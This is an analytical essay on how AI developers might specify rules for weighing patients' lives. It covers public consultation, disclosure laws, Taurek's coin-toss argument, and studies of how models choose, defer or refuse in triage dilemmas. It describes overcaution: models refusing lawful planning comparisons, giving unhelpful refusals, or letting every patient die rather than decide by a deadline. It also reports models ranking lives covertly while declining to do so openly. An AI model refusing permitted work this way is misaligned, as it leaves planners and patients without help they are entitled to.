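In *What's in a Name?*, Dockins, Maguire and colleagues (2018) used seven focus groups to test alternatives to the term "value of a statistical life". They asked 29 members of the public to discuss the idea and suggest names, then had 36 EPA employees who weren't economists rank 17 terms. Most participants put "value of a statistical life" at or near the bottom. "Value of improved chance of survival" ranked highest, but doctors and malpractice lawyers already use similar phrases for other things, so the researchers recommended the runner-up, "value of reduced mortality risk".

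The EPA never formally adopted the new term it proposed, and its 2024 guidance still uses "value of statistical life". The name may not have mattered much. The focus groups showed which words people like, but the researchers didn't test whether a new name would make a representative sample of the public more willing to accept the idea. One participant who read an article with a substitute term, "mortality risk reduction benefit", still found it "a little bit cold". The protesters of 2003 were angry about the 37%, which a new name would not have changed.

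Participants also worried that a softer term might "lead people not to realize what they are talking about". A developer runs the same risk if it calls a senior discount a "life-stage adjustment". Readers might not object at first, but a journalist could still work out how the adjustment affects an 80-year-old, and the company would then seem to have hidden it.

### Asking the public

In 2002 NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public and soon asked it when age should affect treatment. The council struggled at first, reporting in its interim paper that it was not possible "to give a yes or no answer to the overall question" (quoted in HSJ, 2003).

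The NICE Citizens Council's final report was more definite. Twenty-two members voted to accept using age in decisions about value for money when it indicates a patient's likely risk, and 25 would be more generous to age groups that are more likely to benefit. But 22 opposed favoring people for their social roles at different ages, and 21 opposed favoring those who have had less chance to experience life (the fair innings argument).

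NICE drew on this in draft guidance, writing that "where age is an indicator of benefit or risk, age discrimination is appropriate". NICE ruled out other uses of age, but The Independent's headline was *NHS can discriminate on age grounds, says watchdog*. Older people's charities attacked the draft, according to Community Care, and a policy adviser at Age Concern objected that it assumed everyone of a certain age was alike. Deliberation didn't prevent a backlash, and NICE made it worse by using the word "discrimination" itself.

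The council was a good guide to which rules would fail. Years later NICE rejected a measure based on patients' contribution to society, and Norway dropped a criterion close to fair innings after public objections. The council had opposed both ideas. It had accepted using age as a sign of risk or benefit, as most of the lasting health-care rules do. A developer might therefore learn more from a citizens' panel about which rules to avoid than about how to protect the one it chooses.

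The wider evidence is modest. Hutton Ferris and Kniess find no proof that citizens' assemblies reliably improve decisions, and note that most get little media or public attention. In Oregon in the late 1980s, a public consultation ranked vasectomies above hip replacements. People may also feel manipulated if an organization consults them only for show.

AI companies have done little of this. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* finds that, with few exceptions, current methods of aligning models allow no meaningful public participation. One exception was OpenAI's survey, published in August 2025, of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that respondents largely agreed with its Model Spec, and it changed some passages where they didn't. The October 2025 version still had no rule on whose life comes first. Surveys like this also collect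 people's preferences without having them debate one another, and that debate was the point of the Citizens Council.

A cheaper alternative would be to have a model simulate the public's objections. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites research in which such simulations failed to meet the standards of real deliberation on contested moral questions. It also draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between working out a justification alone and offering it to the people affected, who can answer back.

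### Publishing the reasons

Daniels and Sabin expected people to find rationing more acceptable if they could see the reasons for it. Evidence for this is hard to find. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* sets out a plan to audit how local health bodies in England made their decisions, but reports no results. The experiments on reframing suggest that people object less to a tradeoff when they hear what it will achieve, although these experiments tested descriptions of a policy rather than official documents.

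Members of Dockins and colleagues' first focus group asked how economists calculate a VSL, so the researchers gave the second group a worked example about paying for extra lifeguards at a beach. The example helped people understand the idea, but the conversation then drifted to where they liked to swim and how to avoid drowning.

A developer that explains its rule with a story about two groups of patients should expect something similar. Some readers will ask why the hospital didn't order more of the drug. The explanation may still be worth publishing even if it calms nobody, because it helps the model apply the rule and gives the people who lose out something to challenge.

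### What disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, including what they designed the model to optimize for. It doesn't require developers to publish a specification, and companies don't have to publish the ones they give regulators under the EU's code of practice.

More importantly for patients, the Act treats emergency triage systems as high-risk. Under the rules for such systems, suppliers have to tell a hospital about a system's capabilities and limits, and anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the hospital to explain the system's part in it. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

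American state laws on the most advanced models mainly address catastrophic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage these risks and to report the intended uses of each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar focus. Neither law requires a developer to publish a specification or explain how its model would choose between patients.

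A developer that publishes a rule for weighing lives, despite possible backlash, takes on a legal risk it could avoid by saying nothing. If it promises to count every life equally and knowingly trains its model to do something else, customers could accuse it of deception under ordinary consumer law. This legal risk makes the promise more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

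## Specifying that the model refuse to rank lives

A developer that doesn't want to defend any ranking of patients can tell its model to refuse to rank lives. That instruction can mean at least four things, and an agent distributing a treatment would behave differently under each.

### Four kinds of refusal

The model can decline to give an opinion. If a user asks whether eight 80-year-olds or three 30-year-olds should get a treatment, it replies that it won't say which group should.

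The model can explain the competing views without choosing between them, as OpenAI's 2025 Spec recommended for contested moral questions. The user would learn that Plan A saves more people and Plan B saves more years of life, and why people disagree about which matters more.

The model can hand the decision to a responsible human, but to do so it has to find a doctor with the authority to decide, tell her how much time is left, and hold the treatment until she replies.

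The agent can instead decide who lives by a rule that ignores the patients' personal features, such as a coin toss.

| Kind of refusal | If a doctor answers in time | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to give an opinion | She chooses without help | The treatment expires and all eleven die |
| Explaining the views | She chooses after reading the arguments | The treatment expires and all eleven die |
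| Handing over the decision | She chooses with the patients' details and the deadline | The treatment expires, unless the agent has a fallback |
| Using a blind rule | The agent doesn't need her | The agent saves three or eight people |

A developer that wants its agent to hand over such decisions should also specify what the agent does when nobody replies, because the fallback makes a large difference. Suppose the doctor would choose Plan A, and *q* is the chance that she answers in time. An agent that waits for her, and does nothing if she is silent, saves 8*q* people on average. An agent that tosses a coin immediately saves 5.5, which is more if *q* is below about 69%. An agent that waits until the last safe moment and then tosses a coin saves 8*q* + 5.5(1 − *q*), which is never fewer than either of the others.

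### Taurek's argument for tossing a coin

The best-known defense of the coin toss is *Should the Numbers Count?*, by the philosopher Taurek (1977). He imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each. If he had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

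Taurek first supposes that the one person is David, whom he knows and likes. He thinks he may give David the drug, and expects many readers to agree. But if five deaths were so much worse than one that a stranger would have a duty to save the five, merely liking David couldn't cancel that duty, just as it couldn't cancel a contractual duty to deliver the drug to the five. He concludes that even a stranger has no duty to save the five.

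Taurek then supposes that David owns the drug. David may surely keep it, and if someone tells him that five deaths are worse than his, he can reply, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five stands to lose the same thing David does, his own life. Nobody suffers a loss five times as great, just as a crowd of people with minor headaches doesn't contain anyone with a migraine. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, but he thinks we shouldn't add people up in the same way.

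If Taurek is right, an agent should refuse to rank patients by number as well as by age. But he sets aside special obligations. In one of his examples, an army doctor has the last of a drug issued for soldiers, and must give it to five of them even if the sixth person is a friend. A hospital's agent is much more like that doctor than like Taurek with his private supply, because it doesn't own the treatment and works for an institution with duties to all eleven patients. Those duties may include saving as many of them as it can.

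### The case for saving more people

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) questioned Taurek's step from David's choice to a bystander's. Taurek assumes that if someone may put himself first, a bystander may put him first too. So if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, we may also save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts this, but most people would find it appalling. An obvious difference is that the man would lose his own arm, while we, like an AI agent, would lose nothing. Morality can allow people to protect their own bodies rather than save a stranger without allowing everyone else to make that choice for them.

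Another common reply to Taurek starts with one patient on each side, where a coin toss seems fair, and then adds a second patient to one side. If the agent still tosses a coin, the added patient can complain that her presence made no difference, although her life is at stake. A defender of Taurek can answer that she did count, because the coin gives her the same chance as everyone else. That answer is somewhat plausible, so the objection probably won't persuade anyone who shares Taurek's starting point.

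Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, argues that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices, and *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (1988) concludes that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a middle position. It suggests that tossing a coin has a moral value of its own, which could outweigh one extra life if the groups were 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 people, but probably not if the groups were as far apart as eight and three.

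### What a ban on ranking by age leaves open

Suppose a specification contains only the sentence "Never rank patients by age." An agent could obey it in several ways:

| Rule | Chance for each older patient | Chance for each younger patient | People saved, on average | Life-years saved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between the plans | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 107 |
| Draw one patient's name and treat that patient's group | 73% | 27% | 6.6 | 87 |
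| Save the larger group | 100% | 0% | 8 | 64 |

All three rules ignore age, and they differ by up to 2.5 lives per decision. The German rule for cars leaves a similar gap. Some philosophers like the second rule because it considers numbers but still gives every patient a chance.

A rule that counts life-years still takes age into account, even if the hospital deletes every date of birth. Eighty-year-olds have fewer years left because of their age, so a record that lists "expected benefit: 8 years" gives the agent much the same information as a date of birth.

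The more years the rule counts, the more it brings age back into the decision. If it counts only whether patients will survive the next five years, all eleven have equal weight. If it counts up to 20 years for each person, a younger patient has two and a half times the weight of an older one, and Plan A still wins by 64 to 60. With a limit above about 21 years, Plan B wins. A developer that wants to count life-years and also ban ranking by age would have to choose a time limit, and that limit would determine how much age matters.

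### How people and models divided kidneys

People often prefer not to choose. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues gave 62 participants 15 cases each in which two patients needed the same kidney, and let them toss a coin instead of picking a patient. Participants chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%, although the patients generally differed in age, drinking or number of dependents.

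Another 60 participants had to pick a patient, with no option to toss a coin. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the results imply that about 70% of the coin-toss choices in the first group would have gone to the more popular patient if that group had also been forced to pick. Many people therefore lean toward one patient but would rather not act on that preference, much like those who chose equal treatment in the surveys on self-driving cars.

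Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (*Who Gets the Kidney?*, 2026) gave 14 of these cases to nine AI models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60 times each. People disagreed with the majority in 17.31% of answers, while the models departed from their own usual choices in only 0.24% to 6.19%, depending on the model. When an 18-year-old and a 32-year-old were otherwise identical, every model chose the 18-year-old every time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may choose differently.

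When the researchers added the option to toss a coin, the models rarely chose it. Replacing the coin toss with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" didn't help much, although the effect varied by model.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on further decisions by the same people. These are the results for the model that improved most, Qwen-3-14B, and for a decision tree, a much simpler program:

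| | Before training | After training | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions when people had to pick a patient | 58% | 77% | 78% |
| Correct predictions when people could toss a coin | 45% | 66% | 64% |

None of the four models tossed a coin before training. Afterwards they often did, but mostly in different cases from the person. More than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not toss one in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Some of this mismatch may be unavoidable, because people find different cases hard. Still, training a model on human choices may teach it to toss a coin more often without teaching it in which cases a person would.

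In a later study, Hosseini and colleagues, an overlapping team, found that models allocated treatment at random, which is nearly the opposite behavior. Most people given such cases favored the patient who had not harmed his own health. Turning on reasoning either had no effect or pushed the models further toward random allocation. Perhaps newer models are more willing to use a lottery. Or the wording may have mattered, because the story explicitly described one patient getting the treatment on the basis of the other's "negative attribute", which makes the unfairness easy to notice.

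### How often current models decline

Models rarely refuse when the prompt demands a verdict. Madur's *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems and pandemic triage. Of 3,000 requests, 37 (1.2%) failed or returned an unusable response, and some of those were technical errors. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports refusal rates of about 1% or less for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

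*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives a higher figure, 4.30%, but two veterinary questions account for most of it. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 121 answers flagged as refusals, but in 118 of them it discussed the question and declined only to put its answer on a numerical scale, a difference that a simple count of refusals would miss.

Small changes in wording can determine whether a model refuses. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, mentioned the trolley problem to GPT-4o and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" In 69 of 100 attempts, GPT-4o either refused or gave no clear answer. When he described the case in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes 99% to 100% of the time. Even with identical wording, the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14% in nine days. GPT-4o is an old model,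 but a developer testing a new one could also mistake a reaction to the word "I" for a policy on ranking lives.

Models hand decisions to a human much more often when the prompt offers that option. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had six open models predict whom a person would save in crashes from the Moral Machine, then either act on the prediction or pass the decision to a human. The models passed between 68% and 100% of the decisions to the human. They had already stated a choice by then, so a doctor who was handed a decision this way would also get a recommendation.

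When models answer in their own words, some refusals are unhelpful. *D2VBench* (2026) examined 100 responses to everyday dilemmas in which the model chose none of the courses of action on offer. Of these, 62 referred the problem to formal channels such as the police or the courts, and the other 38 offered moral generalities with little practical advice.

Studies of how users react when a model won't compare lives are hard to find. Dickerson and colleagues cite research in which people often rated AI moral advice as more balanced or empathetic than human advice, yet were reluctant to give machines moral authority. Such people might welcome a model that explains the options and leaves the choice to them, but be annoyed by one that only says it can't comment.

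### The costs of refusing

An agent that distributes treatment affects who survives even if it never compares two patients. Treating people in order of arrival favors those who live near the hospital. Waiting for a doctor favors patients who can survive the wait. A coin toss between two groups has no such bias, but if one group is larger, it saves fewer people on average than choosing that group.

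Refusal can also deprive planners of lawful analysis. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) quotes guidance on switching, in a crisis, from treating the "sickest first" to treating those "most likely to survive". Someone has to compare such rules before the crisis, as the American kidney committee did with its five designs. If a model classifies this comparison as ranking lives and refuses to help, the planner would still have to write the plan, but with less information. The EPA's 2026 decision to stop pricing health benefits had a similar drawback. A developer can avoid most of this problem by letting the model calculate each rule's effects and leaving the choice to the planner.

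A model may refuse to rank lives when asked but still rank them in its decisions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tested models on 100 everyday dilemmas in which the models learned a person's race and gender either from a label or by solving a logic puzzle. The models made decisions that harmed the person 4.4 percentage points more often with the puzzle, even though they usually solved it. Solving a puzzle may itself disturb a model's judgment, and the study didn't cover age. But it gives developers reason to test their agents both on records that state a patient's age and on records that only suggest the patient is old, such as by mentioning a pension.

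A model may also slant a decision that it leaves to people. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave eleven models 208 cases about rare diseases. The models favored fairness, mostly meaning equal shares, when a committee was deciding, and moved toward the patient's welfare or wishes when a doctor or the patient was deciding. The committee cases may have differed in other ways too, but two hospitals could still get different advice about the same patients because one sends such decisions to a committee and the other to a doctor.

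### Keeping responsibility with people

The best reason to accept these drawbacks is that a person can answer for the decision. A doctor can explain her choice to the family, a court can question her, and the hospital can discipline her or change its rule. An apology from an AI agent is of little use to a family. Handing the decision to a person also keeps the developer from settling a question on which societies disagree.

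Handing the decision to a person only works if that person really decides. A doctor who gets 200 such requests in a night, each with the agent's preferred answer attached, will probably approve most of them without much thought. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also point out that an agent that always hands over its decisions saves nobody any work. It would be better for the hospital to choose a rule in advance and have the agent send only unusual cases to the doctor.

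Their results suggest that a developer could train an agent to do this. They work out that an agent should hand over a decision when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking a human ÷ cost of a wrong decision)

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. A small model trained to reason through this rule applied it almost perfectly, even to a type of decision that was not in its training. Training on the rule worked much better than training on people's coin tosses, probably because it gave the model something explicit to learn.

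But for Plans A and B, the specification would have to name the decisions a human must make, however sure the agent is. If it asked only when unsure, an agent could be 99% sure that life-years are what matter and never ask anyone.

### Where refusal can work

Refusal works best in conversation. If a student asks whether a doctor should save one child or two pensioners, the model can explain the arguments without choosing, since no patient's treatment depends on its answer. It should still answer factual questions. If a daughter asks whether her father's age counts against him on a transplant list, the model should tell her what the list's rules say rather than refuse to compare lives.

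Refusing to rank can also work when the model advises someone who has the authority and time to decide. For the hospital administrator choosing between Plans A and B, the model can set out what each plan would save, identify which facts are uncertain, and leave the choice to her. The developer should check that the model presents both plans fairly, since the order in which it describes them can favor one.

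Refusing to rank lives doesn't work for an agent that must act by a deadline with no human to consult. If the specification says only "do not rank lives", the agent may let every patient die, or follow whatever preference it picked up in training. If the specification adds a fallback, such as a coin toss or saving the larger group, the developer has still written a life-value tradeoff, and the families of patients who are not saved can object to it like any other.

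The company could instead forbid customers to let its agent distribute scarce treatment unless a doctor is on call. Some hospitals would then have to hire more night staff or do without the agent, but they would know this before any patient was waiting.
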